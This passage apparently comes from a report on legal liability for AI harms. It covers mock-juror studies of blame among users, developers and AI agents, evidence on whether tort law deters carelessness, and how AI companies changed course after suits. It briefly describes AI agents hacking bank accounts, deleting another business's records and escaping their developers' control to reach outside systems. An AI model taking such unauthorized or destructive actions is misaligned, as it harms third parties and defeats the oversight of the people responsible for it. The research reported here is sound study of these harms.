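Delaware's 2026 plan for companies run by AI could also affect how liability is divided. A company is a legal person, so someone injured by its agent could sue it even if no human had directed the agent. But owners generally don't have to pay a company's debts. If an AI-run company had $10,000 and a jury assigned it half of a $1 million loss, a victim limited to several liability couldn't recover $490,000 of the company's $500,000 share. Requiring minimum assets or insurance would reduce that shortfall. Without such a requirement, people could use these companies to keep the profits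 from risky agents while leaving most of the losses to victims.

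## Experiments on how judges, jurors and the public assign blame

Most tort cases settle, so what a company pays usually depends more on its forecast of a jury's verdict than on an actual verdict. Suppose an injured person demands $1 million and the company's lawyers put the chance of losing before a jury at 50%. Leaving aside legal fees, the company should settle for anything below $500,000. If the company ignored a warning and that raises the chance of losing to 75%, the figure rises to $750,000.

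Researchers have few verdicts about AI to base forecasts on, so they have turned to mock jurors. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who works on these experiments, says they can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, how its doctors should use it, and whether to settle after an error.

Researchers usually write several versions of a case that differ in one fact and give each participant one version at random. A difference between the groups' average answers should then come from that fact. Some researchers ask participants whether the defendant is liable, some ask them to rate each party's blame, and some ask them to divide the fault into percentages. A participant can rate both the user's and the developer's blame at 80 out of 100, so ratings don't show how much each would pay.

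### AI agents that choose their own methods

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In the first, a user asked an AI system to make money, and it chose to do so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

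The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user decided. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, the user's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 47. When the user asked only for money, the user's averaged 50 and the AI's 74. These ratings hardly changed when the system also chose the goal itself, seeking money to gain influence. Blame depended on who chose the harmful method. Jurors with the same intuition would be lenient toward the man whose agent hacked a fitness studio's booking system, which is also the result under Yao's framework.

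A victim can't collect damages from an AI system, so the fourth study, which added a developer, is more useful for understanding deterrence. The developer had either ignored test results showing that the system could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants blamed the user less than in the second study, especially when the user had asked only for money, and judged the AI system about the same. They judged the developer similarly for skipping the tests and for ignoring the results. If jurors judge the same way, a developer gains little by skipping tests. But the user had asked for hacking in the version where the developer ignored the results and only for money in the version where the developer skipped the tests, so the study did not isolate the effect of testing.

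The fifth study described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The blame rating for a user who had asked only for money averaged 28, compared with 50 in the second study for the same conduct. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because participants were recruited separately for each study. It still suggests that a user's lawyer could benefit from explaining how many components and companies are involved in an agent.

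### Where the blame goes when the AI can't bear it

A real verdict form would not list the AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how mock jurors respond to that omission. They gave 199 Americans two of four cases each. Every case involved a $100,000 loss and an AI that a single company had both developed and deployed. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deleted a neighboring store's records from a server the two businesses shared.

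Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in 37% of the answers to a case about deleted records, but in only 16% of the answers to one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice.

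Three participants gave identical first answers when dividing blame for the leak of a novel through a chatbot: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the friend who had uploaded the manuscript, and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were very different. The last column shows what the company would owe under several liability.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
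| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third put more on the victim and the user and less on the company than before.

In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes people like the second participant, who may not have wanted to protect the company. In only 27% did participants move more to the victim or user than proportional scaling would. The 27% figure better measures leniency toward the company, but it may include participants who simply changed their minds, because no comparison group answered twice without the new instruction. Even so, few participants treated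 the company as vicariously liable for its AI.

In a final round, the researchers taught most participants a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies any payment to a victim who bears at least half the fault. A calculator showed what each answer would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without a sharp threshold. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let the victim recover damages, and gave the same reasons as before.

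Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to blame a rich company that was not at fault. The experiment supports this only weakly, because participants did not know which parties could afford to pay and so had little reason to shift blame to help the victim get compensated. Real juries may also respond more strongly. An earlier study of verdicts by Best and Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would bar recovery. Joint liability would also not help a victim who has to bear the AI's share.

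### Doctors who overrule an AI system

Researchers have tested medical cases, in which the doctor is the user and the hospital is the deployer, more thoroughly than cases about AI agents. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a chest abnormality.

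In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was half when both the radiologist and an AI system had missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. When both had missed the bleed and participants knew how often the AI's "no bleed" results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also made participants more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is nearly perfect until told otherwise. Doctors and hospitals therefore have a reason to ask developers for error rates before they buy.

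How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. In a follow-up published in March 2026, the team gave 282 people a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had fallen short of the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. A court can easily see whether a radiologist took the precaution of reading a scan twice. But Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that the penalty for disagreeing with the AI also pushes radiologists to go along with it, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

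*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that found similar pressure. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and analyzed 1,356 of their answers. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusually high dose of a chemotherapy drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

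Accepting standard advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. Accepting unusual advice scored 5.09, although legal scholars had warned that doing so would expose doctors to lawsuits. Rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose scored lower, at 4.55, so giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor.

In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and found the same general pattern (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). But the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. A lawyer forecasting a verdict today can rely more on the direction of this effect than on its size.

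They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians scored accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. This is the closest available evidence on how a court without a jury would decide, though the physicians were stand-ins for those experts and none was a judge.

In all these medical experiments, participants answered questions only about the doctor. The results show which facts increase or reduce blame on the AI's user, but participants had no way to blame the hospital or the AI's developer.

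### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Research on automated cars compares the blame people assign to the person with the blame they assign to the manufacturer. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies with 786, 382 and 586 participants. In each case a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and each driver could be a human or a machine.

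When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, they blamed the machine less than the human. In the second study, a fully automated car and its maker received an average blame rating of 76. The rating fell to 60 when a human was supposed to supervise the machine, and to 49 when the human drove and the machine supervised. Blame shifted from the manufacturer toward the user when a human could have intervened. This effect disappeared in the third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries set the rules, they may put too little pressure on the makers of such cars.

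*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that participants mostly blamed the driver, even when they recognized that the driver had become less able to intervene. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* likewise put 67% of the fault on the driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. Both results can be right if people judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when a human shares control.

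An AI agent that asks its user to approve risky actions, as Yao recommends, is like a supervised car. If jurors judge agents as they judge cars, even an approval button that users click without reading could shift blame from the developer to the user. A developer concerned only with liability might then add the button instead of making the agent safer.

### What written cases leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short description by themselves. Real jurors hear witnesses, competing experts and lawyers, and then argue with one another. Discussion might correct individual biases, but it could also magnify them. If half the public favors the plaintiff, a randomly chosen jury of 12 will start with a majority for the plaintiff about 39% of the time. If three-quarters do, the figure is about 95%. Where the initial majority usually prevails, a moderate shift in individual opinion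 could nearly decide the case.

The descriptions also state as fact things that lawyers would dispute. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The samples differ from juries too. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up.

Blame also does not fully predict how much people expect a party to pay. An earlier study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues summarize, found that people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. None of the experiments described here tested punitive damages, which made up most of the award against Tesla.

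The largest gap concerns impersonation. No published experiment appears to have asked mock jurors to decide a publicity or defamation claim over AI-generated material, or to value the damage to someone's reputation. The closest is the fake kidnapping case, in which a fan made several recordings of an influencer's voice, only one of them with the company's AI tool, and a scammer used one of the recordings to take $100,000 from her husband. The researchers deliberately wrote the case so that nothing tied the company to the loss, and the police could not tell which recording the scammer had used. In one part of the study, 44 of 52 answers assigned the company no fault. Participants also had no option to blame the scammer, who would probably receive most of the fault in a real trial. The answers therefore can't be used to predict how a jury would treat a toolmaker whose clone had certainly deceived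 the victim.

Participants in experiments are also told about every party they can blame, but real victims often can't identify them all. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyzed a database of AI incidents and found that deepfakes accounted for 80% of the cases in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known.

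## Studies of whether liability changed behaviour in medicine, cars and consumer products

Experiments with mock jurors help predict what a company will have to pay. Economists have spent decades studying the real behavior of doctors, drivers and manufacturers to see whether the prospect of paying makes them more careful. They can't assign liability at random, so they look for a law that raised or lowered it for reasons unrelated to safety. They then compare the people the law affected with people it didn't.

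If liability deters carelessness, lowering it should make care worse. Suppose a state caps damages for pain and suffering, and preventable injuries in its hospitals rise from 100 to 115 per 10,000 patients. Over the same years, they rise from 100 to 103 in states without a cap. A researcher would attribute 12 of the 15 extra injuries to the cap, assuming that hospitals in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

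That assumption is often doubtful. States tend to pass several changes to tort law at once, often while insurance prices are rising, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. Caps also take effect slowly because they usually apply only to later lawsuits or injuries. *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, by Donohue and Ho, found that standard estimates for caps adopted between 1991 and 2004 depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. Their own method showed no effect on the number of claims against doctors. Public Citizen reports that Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman accounted for the delay and found that caps reduced both the rate of claims and the average payout. Economists who can't agree on whether a cap reduced liability will have even more trouble agreeing on whether it changed anyone's behavior.

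### Injuries and tests in hospitals

Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* provides some of the best evidence that malpractice suits make hospitals safer. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages for pain and suffering in the 2000s, with 26 other states. They counted complications that hospitals can usually prevent, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. These complications rose by 10–15% after the caps, according to a review of an early version of the paper on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Deaths did not increase.

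Relias Media, a healthcare publisher, reports that the rise was gradual and included injuries that seldom lead to lawsuits, such as infections from tubes placed in large veins. This doesn't quite fit the theory of deterrence, because a hospital that feared lawsuits less would have most reason to relax its precautions against the injuries that often lead to them. Zabinski and Black think hospitals relaxed their standards generally, but hospitals in the five states may have been getting worse for some other reason.

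Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied military hospitals where some patients could not sue. Active-duty members of the American military can't sue over care from military doctors on a base, though their families can. Both groups can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways too, Frakes and Gruber measured the difference in care between them for active-duty patients and subtracted the difference for patients who could sue in both places. They also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go somewhere they could sue.

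*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study by Frakes and Gruber that used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, and they received 22% less diagnostic testing. Their health was no worse by any measure the researchers used, so the extra testing that liability prompted had no detectable benefit. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. The study covered military doctors, who may respond differently from others because they are more likely to earn a salary than to charge for each test.

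Both findings can be right. A military doctor can order fewer scans for a soldier, who cannot sue, than for the soldier's husband, who can. But a hospital usually has the same system for counting surgical instruments and preventing infections for all its patients, including those who can sue. Comparing patients within military hospitals could therefore miss much of the deterrence Zabinski and Black were looking for.

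Most other studies have found no effect on safety. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Results were more even in obstetrics, where nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one, and for other measures such as patient safety incidents, where seven found no link and five found limited evidence.

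These counts probably make deterrence look weaker than it is. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability partly by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. If careless hospitals attract more lawsuits, and lawsuits make hospitals somewhat safer, the two effects can cancel out, and a study can find no link between lawsuits and safety.

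Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know what their state's law is or that it has changed. Sage and Underhill add that doctors learn about lawsuits from rumors, insurance prices and political campaigns. A cap on damages that nobody notices can't change medical practice, so a study of one may reveal little about the effects of liability that people do notice.

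*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the use of health care without harming patients. A hospital association paid for the research. The paper treats Zabinski and Black's result as one of a few exceptions, along with a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Caps did not consistently reduce testing, and one study found that spending on scans rose.

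Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a finding of no effect may be imprecise. If a study estimates that a cap raised deaths by 2%, give or take 10 percentage points, it can't rule out a rise as large as 12%, so it isn't evidence against deterrence. Hospital deaths are an especially difficult measure because most of them result from illness, not carelessness. A careful hospital has more control over the incidents that Zabinski and Black counted.

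### Accidental deaths and no-fault insurance

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, concluded that reducing liability saved about 24,000 lives between 1981 and 2000. They compared accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, across American states as legislatures changed their tort laws. They suggest that lower liability makes medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that people take more care when they expect less compensation. They couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right.

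The table below gives their estimates for six kinds of reform. The last column comes from a version of the analysis that let each state's death rate follow its own long-term trend, with percentages calculated from their published coefficients.

| Reform | Change in accidental death rate | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
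| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Damages reduced by what the victim's insurance paid | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury can hear about the victim's insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

The benefit of limiting product liability disappears in the last column. The only effect there that is clearly distinguishable from chance is the 3.6% increase in deaths when courts subtract insurance payments from damages. That reform can leave an injurer owing nothing, so the study's most reliable result supports the view that liability deters harm, even though the overall total suggests the opposite.

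Accidental deaths are also a crude measure of how defendants behave. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the total, and in many of these cases the family probably had nobody to sue. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) found the opposite overall result for traffic deaths, estimating that the reforms states passed from 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more of them.

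Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell when states limited the rule, and they think injurers became more careful. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which birth outcomes improved after such limits, three with no effect and none in which outcomes worsened. One possible reason is that a careless party can no longer rely on a richer one to pay its share. If so, joint and several liability could make a business less careful in deploying a developer's agent, even though it should encourage a rich developer to take precautions. But Rubin and Shepherd's estimates for this reform don't show the same benefit, so the evidence is too mixed to settle which rule is better for AI.

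Some states restricted lawsuits over car crashes much more directly. Under no-fault insurance, drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and injured people can sue only if their injuries are serious or expensive enough. A driver who carelessly injures someone is therefore less likely to face a claim.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examined all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, and by more in states that made it harder to sue. The paper equates the increase with 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. That is roughly 6% of all American traffic deaths, but only 16 states had adopted no-fault by 1975, so the actual number would have been smaller.

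Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths, reduced them or had no effect. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and the earlier studies did not separate the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia dealt with this by comparing no-fault states with others where insurance was already compulsory. This was an improvement, but when they looked only at the four years around each change, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The Jotwell review describes the evidence on cars as mixed after nearly a dozen attempts.

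Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance itself makes drivers less careful. They estimate that each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. Compulsory insurance cut that share by 2.4 percentage points, which would imply almost 5% more deaths, but they found no clear change when they measured its effect on deaths directly. They suggest that people who illegally stayed uninsured drove more carefully. Still, the mismatch between the implied and measured effects is a good reason to be cautious about the 2% figure.

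### Small aircraft and medical implants

Product makers are the closest match to AI developers, and the main question about their liability is often whether it does more harm than good. By 1994, Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, some over planes that were decades old. Congress responded by barring product liability claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet, according to *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008).

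When a plane turned 18 years old, its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could do little to change a plane it had sold long before. Helland and Tabarrok could therefore see how the end of the manufacturer's liability affected pilots and owners while the plane's design stayed the same. They found that pilots flew these planes less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% as a result.

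This is good evidence that potential victims take more care when they can't expect compensation. It is much weaker evidence on whether manufacturers would design safer planes if they were liable. Even before 1994, a company designing a plane had little reason to worry about a lawsuit 30 years later. At an interest rate of 7%, a company could cover a $1 million payment due in 30 years by setting aside only about $131,000 today.

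Unlike the maker of an old plane, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model after the first complaint. A model that anyone can download is more like an old plane, since the developer can't recall the copies. Greater care by victims would also do less to prevent voice cloning than to prevent plane crashes, since an actor has no good equivalent of a pilot's decision not to fly at night.

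Liability can also discourage companies from supplying useful products, as Galasso and Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). They studied a sudden increase in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation fell sharply among the implant makers that depended on these suppliers, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not measurably change.

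Something similar could happen if a developer feared paying for harm caused by small businesses that build on its model. It might, for example, refuse to let anyone use the model for medical advice, even if some of those businesses would have been careful. The developer could keep improving its models and selling them for safer uses, so the effect might not show up in its own research.

In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) examined companies sued over their own medical devices. They found that these companies introduced fewer new products after being sued, and so did other companies selling the same kind of device. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and they found no fall in patenting. Lawsuits can thus influence companies that are not defendants, as deterrence requires. But a count of new products doesn't show whether the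 devices that never reached patients were dangerous or useful.

### Comparing the conditions for deterrence with the three AI cases

Liability has the best chance of improving behavior when victims can identify who injured them, the harm is easy to measure, and claims are common. Defendants also need to know how to prevent the harm and have enough money to pay damages. These conditions are an inference from economic theory and from where liability seems to have worked, and no study tests all of them together. Lawsuits over insecure software and stolen data would be a closer comparison for AI than lawsuits over surgery or flying, but economists appear to have studied their effects on safety much less.

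Of the three AI cases, a false statement about which a company has already received a complaint fits these conditions best. A cloned voice and an agent's break-in can meet most of them only in favorable circumstances.

Victims can identify the injurer more easily in some cases than in others. A patient knows which hospital treated them, and both drivers are usually at the scene of a crash. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate that about a third of small-plane accidents led to litigation. A company that sells a catalog of cloned voices is easy to identify, but the maker of the clone in a scam call usually isn't. Someone who sees a false AI Overview knows it came from Google, but the person it describes may never see it. The victim of an agent may need the developer to come forward, as Hugging Face did.

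**Measuring the harm.** A court can start from medical bills when estimating damages, or from lost contracts if a chatbot has defamed a business. An ordinary person may never learn that a false answer lost them a job. A working actor can cite the usual fee for a recording, but distress has no standard price. A company can calculate its costs after a break-in quite precisely, though negligence law may not cover them.

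**Frequency of claims.** Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of American doctors have been sued by patients during their careers, though more than 70% of those claims ended without a payment. Sage and Underhill note that many patients injured by negligence never sue, while some patients file claims without merit. If lawsuits seem random, a doctor has less reason to think that better care will prevent them. Suits over cloned voices, AI defamation and runaway agents are still much rarer than malpractice suits.

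Unlike an individual doctor, an AI company may serve hundreds of millions of people, so its legal department will see the same mistake repeatedly even if very few of them complain. Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better on hospitals than on individual doctors, partly because many medical errors come from how a hospital organizes care. An AI company likewise controls how it trains, tests and monitors its systems, and can change this for all users at once.

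*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found evidence that care improved when states held doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that it got worse after damage caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement occurred where care had been poor, with no detectable effect where it was already good. A clear standard may therefore improve behaviour more than larger awards would, especially among companies that are behind their competitors.

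Clear standards are possible for some AI precautions, such as checking consent before cloning a voice, correcting a false answer after a complaint, or monitoring agents during tests. A clear standard for training an agent never to break into a computer would be much harder to write.

Doctors and drivers usually pay claims through insurance. This helps victims get their money, but Cohen and Dehejia's results suggest that it can also make the insured person less careful. An insurer could counter this by charging careless customers more or requiring precautions, if it can tell who is careless. Google can easily pay a defamed business, and OpenAI could pay for the cleanup after an ordinary break-in. But Lovo's bankruptcy shows that a small voice-cloning company may be unable to pay, and an individual who runs an agent at home may have even less money to lose.

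## How AI companies and insurers have responded to lawsuits

Economists can't yet study how AI companies respond to lawsuits as they have studied hospitals, because the lawsuits are too new and too few have ended. They can only look at what particular companies did after someone sued or threatened to. Timing alone can't show how much a suit contributed to a company's change. A change made before a suit was not a response to it, although the company may have expected to be sued.

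The last column of the table is a judgment about how much of each change the suit or threat explains.

| Suit or threat | Change | Other pressures at the time | Credit due to the suit or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: Brian Hood threatens to sue OpenAI for defamation | By December 2024, ChatGPT stops writing his name | Complaints from other people, European privacy law | Probably large |
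| May 2024: Scarlett Johansson's lawyers write to OpenAI about a voice | OpenAI withdraws the voice that month | Heavy press coverage | Large |
| October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | October 2025: the company announces a ban on open-ended chat for minors | Federal inquiry, new California law, Senate bill | Moderate |
| April 2025: Robby Starbuck sues Meta | August 2025: Meta settles and makes him an adviser | Presidential order on political bias in AI | Large for the appointment, unknown for accuracy |
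| August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | September 2025: OpenAI releases parental controls | Attorneys general, federal inquiry, Senate hearing | Large for the timing |
| October 2025: Senator Marsha Blackburn complains to Google about its Gemma model | Google removes Gemma from its public studio within days | The complaint itself came from a legislator | Small |
| January 15, 2026: Ashley St. Clair sues xAI | xAI had limited Grok's image editing on January 8 and again on January 14 | Regulators in several countries, calls for app stores to act | None for this suit, perhaps some for suits xAI expected |

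### Voices, names and false accusations

The best evidence that publicity law can influence an AI developer is a dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI that never became a lawsuit. In September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a voice called Sky that she thought sounded eerily like hers. Altman had posted the word "her", the title of a film in which she plays an AI system. Her lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it.

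OpenAI said that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson. Under *Midler*, Johansson would have had to prove deliberate imitation, and Altman's request and post would have been useful evidence. Even without the letters, the embarrassment may have been enough to persuade OpenAI to withdraw the voice. Sky was one of several voices, so OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it. An unknown actor could not have put the same pressure on OpenAI.

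Another inexpensive response to false statements about a person is to block the person's name, which OpenAI appears to have done. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely written that he went to prison for bribery he had helped expose. He never filed the suit. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood" or one of a few other names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI never fully explained the list, so the link to Hood's threat is only inferred, though the inference is strong.

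Blocking a name prevents false statements about that person, but it also blocks true ones, including those about other people with the same name. It doesn't protect the next person the model falsely says was convicted of a crime. A company can be expected to respond in roughly this way when it is liable mainly for what it does after a complaint.

Robby Starbuck says Meta tried blocking his name after he complained that its AI had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. He sued in April 2025, and a senior Meta executive apologized publicly within days. Starbuck and Meta settled in August, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. They did not disclose whether Meta paid him.

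Meta would almost certainly not have appointed Starbuck if he had not sued. It is much less clear whether the appointment made its AI more accurate. Political bias and invented crimes are different problems, and Meta has published no evidence that its AI now makes fewer false accusations against ordinary people. Meta also had other reasons to work on political bias. About two weeks before the settlement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only politically neutral AI models.

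Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where anyone could ask it questions, after Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to the company that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. She called this defamation, and Starbuck had sued Google only about a week earlier, so Google's lawyers had reason to be alert. But a senator can also hold hearings and propose laws, which most victims can't. Google said it had never meant consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. The removal made casual users less likely to see false answers, but it didn't make the model more truthful. Developers could still use Gemma, and Google could not recall the copies they had already downloaded.

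xAI first restricted Grok's image tools a week before St. Clair sued. By then three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation before xAI announced further limits on January 14. xAI may have expected lawsuits too, but governments and app stores could have cut off its users immediately, while a lawsuit would take years.

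### Changes after deaths

Companies have made their largest changes after lawsuits over users who died. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce an age check (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). This precaution was expensive because much of the company's audience was young.

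The announcement came a year after Megan Garcia sued and five months after a judge refused to dismiss her case. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Garcia's suit deserves some of the credit because it alerted many of these regulators and lawmakers to the danger. But it's impossible to tell whether the company would have acted because of the lawsuits alone.

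OpenAI responded faster. In August 2025, it promised parental controls on the same day that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, and it released them about a month later. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, and get an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. The speed suggests that the suit, or the publicity around it, at least decided the timing, although 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about children's safety the day before. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters that October, even though the leading suits over chatbot suicides were against other companies.

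Plaintiffs' lawyers don't think the changes went far enough. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that sues technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards weren't enough to protect Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide.

These cases are only a partial guide to cases about impersonation and agents. The people harmed were the companies' own users, and their parents can put pressure on a company by keeping them off its product. Strangers harmed by impersonation or an agent don't have that leverage. The harm was also much more serious than a lost fee or a week of staff time, so juries, reporters and legislators had more reason to care.

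### When the response was cheaper or nothing changed

Some companies have responded to complaints without making their systems safer. Eight months after Wolf River sued Google over a false AI Overview, Google still had not fully corrected it.

Warnings are one of the least expensive ways to respond to lawsuits. Anthropic's contract terms for schools make the customer responsible for judging whether an answer is suitable, and require the customer to tell users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. There is no evidence that Anthropic added these terms because of a particular lawsuit, but after the Walters ruling, a warning like this has legal value even if few people read it.

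Companies can also try to keep disputes out of court. A Texas mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family's claim into private arbitration and had argued that it owed them at most $100. The company denied claiming any such limit.

Confidential settlements, like those with Starbuck and Garcia, also keep a rival's lawyers from estimating the cost of a similar claim.

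Companies whose agents escaped their control changed their practices before anyone sued them. Anthropic, for example, suspended internet access for its internal evaluations. The companies' disclosures have since helped plaintiffs. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, seeking a court order rather than damages. In that case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on press reports of incidents that the companies had disclosed or were investigating. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database.

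Suits like this one give AI companies another reason not to investigate or publish. None has announced that it is publishing less, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if one were.

### How many suits there are and what they have won

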